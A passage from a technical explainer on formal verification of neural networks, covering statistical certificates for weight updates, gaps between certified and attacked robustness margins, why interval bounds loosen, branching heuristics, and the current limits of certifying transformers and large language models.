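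Data from the first task was less useful for choosing which weights to freeze. When the researchers used it to find the weights that mattered most for that task, and froze those instead, the best average was 0.39, with a standard deviation of about 0.25.

They also tried the method on classifiers of hate speech and of sentiment in several languages. In each classifier, a fixed language model turned text into numbers, and only the final linear layer could change. Selection with next-task data did at least as well as no selection in every setting tested. Certifying one layer avoids the loose interval bounds of deep networks, but the guarantee covers only updates to that layer.

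If the next-task data is misleading, the search may free the wrong weights and the network may learn the new task poorly. The certificate for the old task is unaffected, because the final check does not use this data. The developer can therefore pick the next-task examples by hand, or use very few of them.

### When samples are part of the claim

The examples from the old task need more care, because the final check uses them. They give only an estimate of the error rate over the whole population, and the developer has no sound method for correcting a misleading sample. The propose-then-check principle therefore does not apply to this part of the guarantee.

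We can see this by separating the claim about the weights from the claim about the data. For a box $T$ and an example $x$, let $e_T(x)$ be 0 if interval arithmetic proves that every network in the box classifies $x$ correctly, and 1 otherwise. Then for every weight setting $\theta$ in the box,

$$\text{error}(\theta) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[e_T(x)] \;\le\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N e_T(x_i) + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\beta)}{2N}}.$$

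The left-hand inequality, the claim about the weights, is certain if the verifier is correct, because $e_T$ is 1 whenever any network in the box might be wrong. The right-hand inequality, the claim about the data, comes from Hoeffding's inequality and holds with probability at least $1-\beta$. For example, if 8% of 10,000 independent examples fail the check, then with 99% confidence every network in the box has an error rate of at most 9.5% over the whole population. This confidence applies to all of the infinitely many weight settings at once, because the statistical step uses only the single function $e_T$.

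The examples must be independent random draws from the population. Suppose 10% of images are blurred, and the check fails on every blurred image and passes on the others. It would fail on about 10% of a random sample of 10,000 images. If a developer selected only sharp images, the check would never fail and the formula would give a limit of 1.5%, even though some networks in the box might misclassify every blurred image. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues state that, for their statistical argument to hold, these examples cannot be chosen by any heuristic.

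They also warn against leaving out the correction. With a single test example, the search could widen the box until that example was about to fail, and the measured error would still be zero. For $N = 1$ and 99% confidence, the correction is 152 percentage points, so the formula gives no useful guarantee.

The statistical bound also requires the developer to fix the box before drawing the examples for the final check. The paper calls for evaluation data held out from training, but its printed algorithm trains the network and builds the box on the same data. The claim about all the weights then still holds for the examples in the data set, but Hoeffding's inequality does not extend it to new ones.

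A developer can avoid this by training on one set of examples, shaping the boxes on another, and checking them on a third. If the developer chooses among several saved boxes after the check, the correction must allow for all of them, just as it must when choosing among several tested networks. The main Split-MNIST runs saved a box every 20 rounds for 200 rounds, or about ten boxes. With 10,000 fresh examples and 99% confidence, allowing for all ten would raise the correction from 1.5 to 1.9 percentage points.

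## Measuring how conservative a sound certificate is

When a verifier certifies only a small box, the network may become unsafe just outside it, or the verifier's bounds may be too loose to prove more. A tester can investigate by comparing the certified result with the worst result that sampling or an attack has found.

### The bracket

Let $\ell$ be the verifier's lower bound on the safety margin over a region, $m$ the true minimum, and $u$ the lowest margin that any sample or attack has returned. If the verifier is sound, then

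$$\ell \le m \le u, \qquad u - \ell = \underbrace{(m - \ell)}_{\text{conservatism}} + \underbrace{(u - m)}_{\text{search error}}.$$

The tester knows the width $u - \ell$ but usually neither of its two parts. If $\ell > 0$ the region is safe, and if $u \le 0$ it is unsafe, so the width doesn't matter in either case. The region is undecided only when $\ell \le 0 < u$.

Take the network

$$h(x) = 1.5 - \mathrm{ReLU}(x) - \mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$$

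on the interval from 0 to 1. The two units output $x$ and $1-x$, which always add up to 1, so the margin is 0.5 everywhere and every sample returns 0.5. Interval arithmetic treats the units as independent and allows both to be 1 at once, which gives a lower bound of $-0.5$. The bracket runs from $-0.5$ to 0.5, and its whole width is conservatism.

For the one-dimensional network with the pocket at 0.505, the lowest value among the 101 grid samples is 1, the interval bound is about $-494$ and the true minimum is $-1$. The gap between the lowest sample and the bound is about 495, of which about 493 is conservatism and 2 is search error. Both networks pass all their samples and remain undecided, but only the first is safe.

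The much wider bracket is not what marks the second network as unsafe. If we scale up the first network to

$$h(x) = 496 - 495\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) - 495\,\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x),$$

the margin is 1 everywhere and the interval bound is $-494$. This safe network has exactly the same bracket as the one with the pocket.

Splitting the interval separates the two cases. In the original example, divide the interval into $k$ equal parts. On the part from $i/k$ to $(i+1)/k$, the first unit is at most $(i+1)/k$ and the second at most $1 - i/k$, so together they are at most $1 + 1/k$. The lower bound on every part is therefore

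$$0.5 - \frac{1}{k}.$$

Two parts give exactly zero, which is just too low. Three parts prove the interval safe, and four raise the bound to 0.25.

For the network with the pocket, we need far more parts. With 1,250, interval arithmetic proves 1,243 safe and leaves seven undecided, all between 0.5024 and 0.508. At 0.5052, the midpoint of one undecided part, the network outputs $-0.9$, so no amount of splitting could have certified the whole interval. But splitting did narrow the search for a counterexample to those seven parts.

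### Narrowing the bracket from either side

A stronger attack can only lower $u$, and a tighter bound can only raise $\ell$. A million more samples from the first network would all return 0.5 and leave its safety undecided. If a network is unsafe, a sound bound cannot exceed zero, however much computing time the verifier gets.

If several different attacks all end at the same $u$, the tester may reasonably suspect that the remaining width is mostly conservatism, but the ten-input pocket showed that this can be wrong. An exact solver can check it on networks that are small enough. Uddin and colleagues ran both an exact solver and CROWN, a bound-propagation method, on a two-input network with 16 hidden units. With both methods, they found that an edit preserved a skill up to a distance of 0.0996 beyond the original region, so CROWN's bound had no measurable conservatism there. They warn that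 this accuracy does not carry over to their larger transformer, for which they have no exact solver.

If $\ell$ exceeds $u$, something is wrong. Shi and colleagues point out that published results list the verifier Marabou as having proofs for 96 of 100 images on a network where PGD had left only 92 images unrefuted. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, includes a check that compares sampled runs with its computed bounds.

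Rounding can also make the two ends cross slightly. The 2026 competition therefore had an intermediate category for counterexamples whose output missed the unsafe range by at most $10^{-4}$. According to Ladner and colleagues, a tool that found such a counterexample received full points, but the organisers did not use the counterexample to overrule another tool's proof.

### The ratio of attacked to certified radius

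Researchers often ask how far an input can move before the output becomes unacceptable. The certified radius is then at most the true radius, which is at most the radius at which an attack first succeeds, and

$$\frac{\text{attacked}}{\text{certified}} = \frac{\text{attacked}}{\text{true}} \times \frac{\text{true}}{\text{certified}}.$$

A ratio of 3 could mean that the certified radius is a third of the true radius and the attack finds the closest counterexample, or that the certified radius is exact and the attack finds no counterexample closer than three times that radius.

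Zhang and Frank (2026), in *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression*, measured this ratio for a network that predicts how far a handwritten digit has been rotated. They certify the smoothed prediction, which is the average over many noisy copies of the image, and the certificate gives a distance within which that average changes by at most 10 degrees. The simplest version of their formula is

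$$R = \sigma\sqrt{\ln\!\left(1 + \frac{\epsilon^2}{C}\right)},$$

where $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, $\epsilon$ the permitted change and $C$ the variance of the network's outputs on the noisy copies. The version they tested also uses the slope and the average of these outputs.

Zhang and Frank estimate these quantities from samples, so the certificate is valid only with a chosen confidence. If $\sigma$ is 0.5 and the true variance is 100 square degrees, the radius is 0.42. A sample estimate of 50 for the variance would give a radius of 0.52, which is too large. They use an upper confidence limit on the variance to make this error unlikely, but their limits rely on a large-sample approximation.

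The comparison between the certificate and PGD used 100 images. On 18 of these, PGD found no adversarial example up to its search limit of 5.0, and the ratios below exclude those images. On the other 82, the certified radius averaged 0.146 and the attacked radius 0.504. The ratio of attacked to certified radius had a mean of 3.41 and a median of 3.48.

Leaving out the 18 images lowers the mean considerably. The paper's averages imply that the certified radii for these images were around 0.2, so their ratios would average at least about 25, and the mean over all 100 images would be at least 7. These figures don't show whether the certificate was very conservative on the 18 images or the attack failed.

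On two images the ratio was below 1, at 0.39 and 0.65, which means the attack changed the prediction by more than 10 degrees within the certified radius. Zhang and Frank attribute this to sampling error in the certificates, and note that two failures in 100 fit a 95% confidence level. But an attack exposes a false certificate only if it succeeds inside the certified radius. If the true radius is 0.1, the certified radius is 0.15 and the attack first succeeds at 0.5, the certificate is false even though the ratio is 3.3. The real failure rate could therefore be higher than 2%.

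The paper also describes the certificates for the 18 excluded images as definitely sound, because the attacked radius is at least 5.0. This would follow only if PGD had missed no counterexamples. A missed counterexample makes the attacked radius too large, because the search moves further out when PGD finds none. Zhang and Frank write instead, in their list of limitations, that a failure to find the worst case may make the radius too small.

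Uddin and colleagues report three brackets for a small transformer from which they removed one skill while preserving another. The radius is the amount of noise that can be added to the network's internal representation of its input:

| Claim | Certified radius | Attacked radius | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skill removed | 0.0091 | 0.03 | 3.3 |
| Other skill preserved, first claim | 0.0079 | 0.05 | 6.3 |
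| Other skill preserved, second claim | 0.0098 | 0.1 | 10.2 |

The researchers attribute the gaps to the looseness of their prover. Looseness very likely explains part of them, since CROWN has to approximate the exponentials and divisions inside a transformer. But their theorem shows how a finite search can miss a counterexample, so search error may also account for some of the width. The attacked radii are also round numbers, which suggests that the researchers tried the attack at only a few distances. If so, it might have succeeded at a somewhat smaller one.

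### Accuracy under attack and certified accuracy

Another common measure counts test images. Accuracy under attack is the share of images that the network still classifies correctly when attacked. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and the verifier proves safe. The share that is both correctly classified and safe lies between them.

Shi and colleagues give such counts for small image networks of several types. In the table, "4 × 64" means an LSTM (a network that reads its input in steps) with 4 steps and 64 units, and for the vision transformers the numbers are layers and attention heads:

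| Network | Proved without splitting | Proved with splitting | Not refuted by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, 4 × 64 | 9 | 14 | 100 |
| Vision transformer, 1 × 3 | 1 | 49 | 67 |
| Vision transformer, 1 × 6 | 3 | 72 | 92 |
| Vision transformer, 2 × 6 | 7 | 56 | 69 |

For the first transformer, splitting reduced the number of undecided images from 66 to 18. The network did not change, so at least 48 of the 66 had been undecided only because the analysis was conservative.

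These counts overstate the gap for the networks as a whole, because Shi and colleagues had first removed every image that a basic verifier could prove safe. The gap also depends on the region chosen. It is close to zero when the box is so small that even interval arithmetic can certify nearly every correctly classified image, or so large that the attack refutes them all.

A small gap therefore does not mean that a network is good. In Huang and colleagues' experiments, the gap was about 75 percentage points for the network trained without a Lipschitz limit, because they could not certify any of its images, and 25 points for the one trained with the limit. The second network is better for someone who needs a proof. But the first could be truly safe on anywhere from none to 75% of the images, so the gap does not show which network is safe on more of them.

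Counting images also hides how close each attempt came. An image with a lower bound of $-0.001$ might need one more split, and one with a bound of $-494$ might need millions, but both count as undecided.

### The share of volume covered

A verifier that cannot certify a whole region may still certify parts of it, and a tester can measure what share of the safe volume those parts cover. *LEVIS* (Chehade, Li and colleagues, 2025) covers the safe inputs of a ReLU network with balls. For a given centre, it finds the nearest counterexample by mixed-integer programming, which represents each ReLU by an on-off variable and finds the best solution over all combinations. Every point closer to the centre than that counterexample is safe. It then adds more balls around new centres.

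Apart from numerical error, the radius of each ball is not conservative, but the ball can still cover only a tiny share of the safe volume. Suppose the safe inputs form a ten-dimensional cube. The largest ball that fits around its centre, measured by straight-line distance, fills only 0.25% of the cube and misses the other 99.75% because of its shape.

In many dimensions, a slightly smaller radius means a far smaller volume. A box with sides 10% shorter than those of the largest safe box has 35% of its volume in ten dimensions, but only about $10^{-36}$ of its volume in the 784 dimensions of a 784-pixel image. A certificate for the smaller box would look useless if judged only by volume, although it allows 90% of the largest safe change to each pixel.

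High coverage can also be misleading. PREMAP's polytopes covered an estimated 100% of a box whose safety remained undecided. A certificate for everything except the ten-input pocket would cover more than 99.9999999% of the cube but exclude the region an attacker would choose.

Chehade and colleagues also offer a version that is up to six times as fast. It uses an ordinary optimiser and needs on-off variables only for the units that the optimiser leaves unclear. They prove that it finds the nearest counterexample under certain conditions, and in their experiments its error was at most 0.004. When the conditions fail, it may return a counterexample that is not the nearest. The ball is then too large and can contain unsafe inputs, so an error in the search can make the certificate wrong.

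### Why interval bounds loosen

Interval arithmetic keeps a range for each unit but forgets how the units depend on one another. Suppose that a layer replaces two numbers $a$ and $b$ by

$$\frac{a+b}{\sqrt 2} \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{a-b}{\sqrt 2}.$$

If we apply the layer twice, we get $a$ and $b$ back. But interval arithmetic multiplies the radius of each range by $\sqrt 2$ each time, so after two layers the ranges are twice as wide as they should be. (We can add constants that keep every ReLU on, so that the units do not interfere.)

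A layer of $n$ units can work the same way if every weight is $1/\sqrt n$ or $-1/\sqrt n$ in a suitable pattern. Two layers again return the original numbers, but interval arithmetic multiplies the radius by $\sqrt n$ at each layer. After an even number $L$ of layers, the ranges are too wide by a factor of

$$n^{L/2}.$$

For 64 units and four layers, this is 4,096. Real layers rarely undo each other exactly, but interval arithmetic also misses partial cancellation, and the error grows with both width and depth. Training can limit this growth by keeping the weights small or penalising loose bounds.

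### Tighter bounds and what they cost

Linear relaxation tracks how each unit depends on the input, so opposing effects can cancel. In the example with $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, both units are on throughout the interval. The verifier adds $x$ and $1-x$, gets 1, and finds the exact margin of 0.5 without splitting.

Error arises at units that can be either on or off. If a unit's input $z$ can be anything from $-a$ to $a$, the tightest straight line above the ReLU passes through $a/2$ at $z = 0$, where the true output is 0. Loose limits in one layer therefore leave more units uncertain in the next and increase the error at each one.

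The verifier needs bounds on the inner layers before it can draw these lines. It usually computes them by treating each inner layer as the output and running bound propagation again, so a deeper network needs more passes, whereas interval arithmetic needs only one.

Shi and colleagues found that wider networks were harder to certify, even with linear relaxation and splitting. For four-layer networks with a sine function in place of ReLU, they proved 60 of 100 hard images safe with 100 units per layer, 35 with 200 and 22 with 500. Depth had mixed effects. Going from four layers to six raised the count from 58 to 64 for sigmoid networks with 100 units per layer, but lowered it from 49 to 10 for tanh networks. The researchers trained each network and selected its hard images separately, so these comparisons do not isolate the effect of size.

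A good linear bound can still give a poor answer if the verifier evaluates it over too large a set. In *Fit-LRP*, Yarbrough, Wayment and colleagues (2026) study a spacecraft approaching a dock, with eight-sided limits on position and speed defining the region to verify. A standard verifier encloses this region in a box and takes the linear bound's worst value over the box. This gave a safety margin of $-23.1$, at a corner outside the region. Evaluating the same bound over the actual region gave $+0.82$, which proves safety without any splitting.

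They also certified the stability of a simulated robot arm, region by region. In the hardest region, the true margin was only 0.000053, so the verifier had to reduce its conservatism below that figure. The standard method needed 36,372 subproblems and 103 seconds, while the fitted bound reduced this to 1,890 subproblems and 10.4 seconds. Solving the extra optimisation problems took less time than the verifier saved by creating fewer subproblems.

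Splitting works for any network, but the number of parts can grow very quickly. In the example with bound $0.5 - 1/k$, halving the conservatism takes twice as many parts. If a network has ten inputs and the verifier has to cut all of them equally finely, halving the conservatism takes $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as many. If the verifier splits at units instead of inputs, each unit can double the number of parts, so the choice of unit matters a great deal.

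Davis, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification*, choose it by trying out the split in advance. Their method shortlists 10 to 15 units, simulates splitting on each and then splitting once more, and measures the progress in the resulting parts. One version counts how many other units become definitely on or definitely off. If a split settles $a$ units in one half and $b$ in the other, its score is

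$$\frac{ab}{a+b+1}.$$

The formula gives balanced splits a higher score because the verifier has to finish both halves. Settling 5 units in each half scores 2.3, while settling 9 in one and 1 in the other scores 0.8. The method simulates splits only near the start of the search, where a bad choice affects everything that follows, and then returns to a faster rule.

They added it to Marabou and α,β-CROWN. The table gives some of the results, with the α,β-CROWN figures added up over six image networks:

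| Verifier and problems | Total | Solved with the usual rule | Solved with lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marabou, activation patterns | 235 | 30 | 47 |
| Marabou, computer systems | 120 | 82 | 94 |
| Marabou, digits (4 layers of 256 units) | 500 | 298 | 295 |
| α,β-CROWN, images | 1,072 | 617 | 619 |

The first row shows the largest gain, 57%. α,β-CROWN already used a one-split lookahead, so it had less room to improve. It solved two more problems and was 15% to 24% faster on safe regions that required splitting. The simulation is wasted on easy problems, one of which took Marabou 2.48 seconds instead of 0.22. On a hard problem, the time fell from 538 seconds to 66.

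Even with lookahead, α,β-CROWN left 453 of the 1,072 image problems undecided within limits of 200 to 450 seconds.

### What researchers had certified by 2026

The largest networks in these experiments are image classifiers. Davis and colleagues report that their CIFAR and TinyImageNet networks have 14.4 to 31.6 million parameters. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs, α,β-CROWN with lookahead settled 130 of 200 problems, including 117 proofs of safety that required splitting.

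Transformers, the type of network behind large language models, are harder to certify because they multiply and divide quantities that depend on the input. Shi and colleagues certified vision transformers with one or two layers against changes of one brightness step per pixel. Uddin and colleagues applied bound propagation to a transformer with two layers, a width of 64 units and four attention heads, which combine information from different positions in the input. Their exact solver worked on a simplified transformer only 8 units wide with two heads. With one head and a width of 16, it finished in 120 seconds without noise but ran out of time with noise of 0.005.

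The number of parameters is therefore a poor guide to what a verifier can handle. A verifier may handle a network with millions of parameters if most of its units cannot switch anywhere in a small region, yet fail on a tiny network in which many units can switch.

*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) sets out methods for models on the scale of BERT-tiny and GPT-2, two early pretrained language models. The methods aim to certify findings about parts of a model, such as what an attention head does, over a neighbourhood of inputs. When the neighbourhood was an ordinary ball of radius 0.002, the bounds for two heads in the first layer of BERT-tiny were too loose to tell the heads apart. Bounds over a region fitted to several paraphrases of a sentence did distinguish them. A certificate for one head does not cover the text that the whole model produces.

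*Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) applies methods for splitting large models across several processors to verification. This helps when a model does not fit in memory, but it does not tighten a loose bound.

Large language models are hard to certify partly because they have billions of parameters. The certified regions are also much smaller than the changes a user makes by changing words in a prompt. In Uddin and colleagues' transformer, replacing one token (a word or piece of a word) moves the internal representation by at least 2.94, about 324 times the certified radius. The certificate also needs a margin that a program can compute. Uddin and colleagues removed skills with exact definitions, such as deciding whether a text contains more opening than closing quotation marks, but nobody has an equally exact test for whether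 an answer helps someone do harm.

Worst-case proofs can currently cover small classifiers, controllers and selected components, but claims about the behaviour of a whole large language model still have to rest on tests or statistical bounds. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) takes the statistical approach.

### Does conservatism reject usable systems?

An engineer could object that a conservative verifier rejects systems that work. The first example in this section is safe everywhere by a margin of 0.5, but interval arithmetic fails to certify it. Without splitting, the verifier in Shi and colleagues' experiment would have failed to certify 48 images that it later proved safe. Requiring a certificate may also lead developers to choose networks that are easy to certify, even if these perform worse.

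The objection is right that "undecided" does not mean "unsafe". However, replacing the certified bound with the lowest sampled margin exchanges an error that can only make a system look less safe for one that can only make it look safer. More computation can often reduce the bound's conservatism, and the tester can see the improvement, whereas the search error in sampling may stay the same through a billion samples without any sign that it exists.

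Which error is worse depends on the application. In the earlier filtering example, 64 candidates survived the attack and four of them were unsafe. If holding back a safe candidate does 1 unit of harm and releasing an unsafe one does $L$ units, releasing all 64 is better than holding them all back only if $4L < 60$, or $L < 15$. That may be true for a photo-sorting program, but it is not for an aircraft controller. In practice, the tester also would not know that four candidates were unsafe.

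A bound that fails to prove safety can still help with such decisions, because it limits how far the true minimum margin can lie below the lowest sampled one. Suppose a robot must stay at least 1 metre from people, and the safety margin is its distance minus 1 metre. If the lowest sampled margin is 0.30 and the certified bound is $-0.02$, the robot may break the rule, but it never comes closer than 98 centimetres. The engineer can then decide whether 2 centimetres matter, or require 1.02 metres in the design and have a proof for the original limit. If the bound were $-0.90$ with the same samples, the robot might come as close as 10 centimetres.
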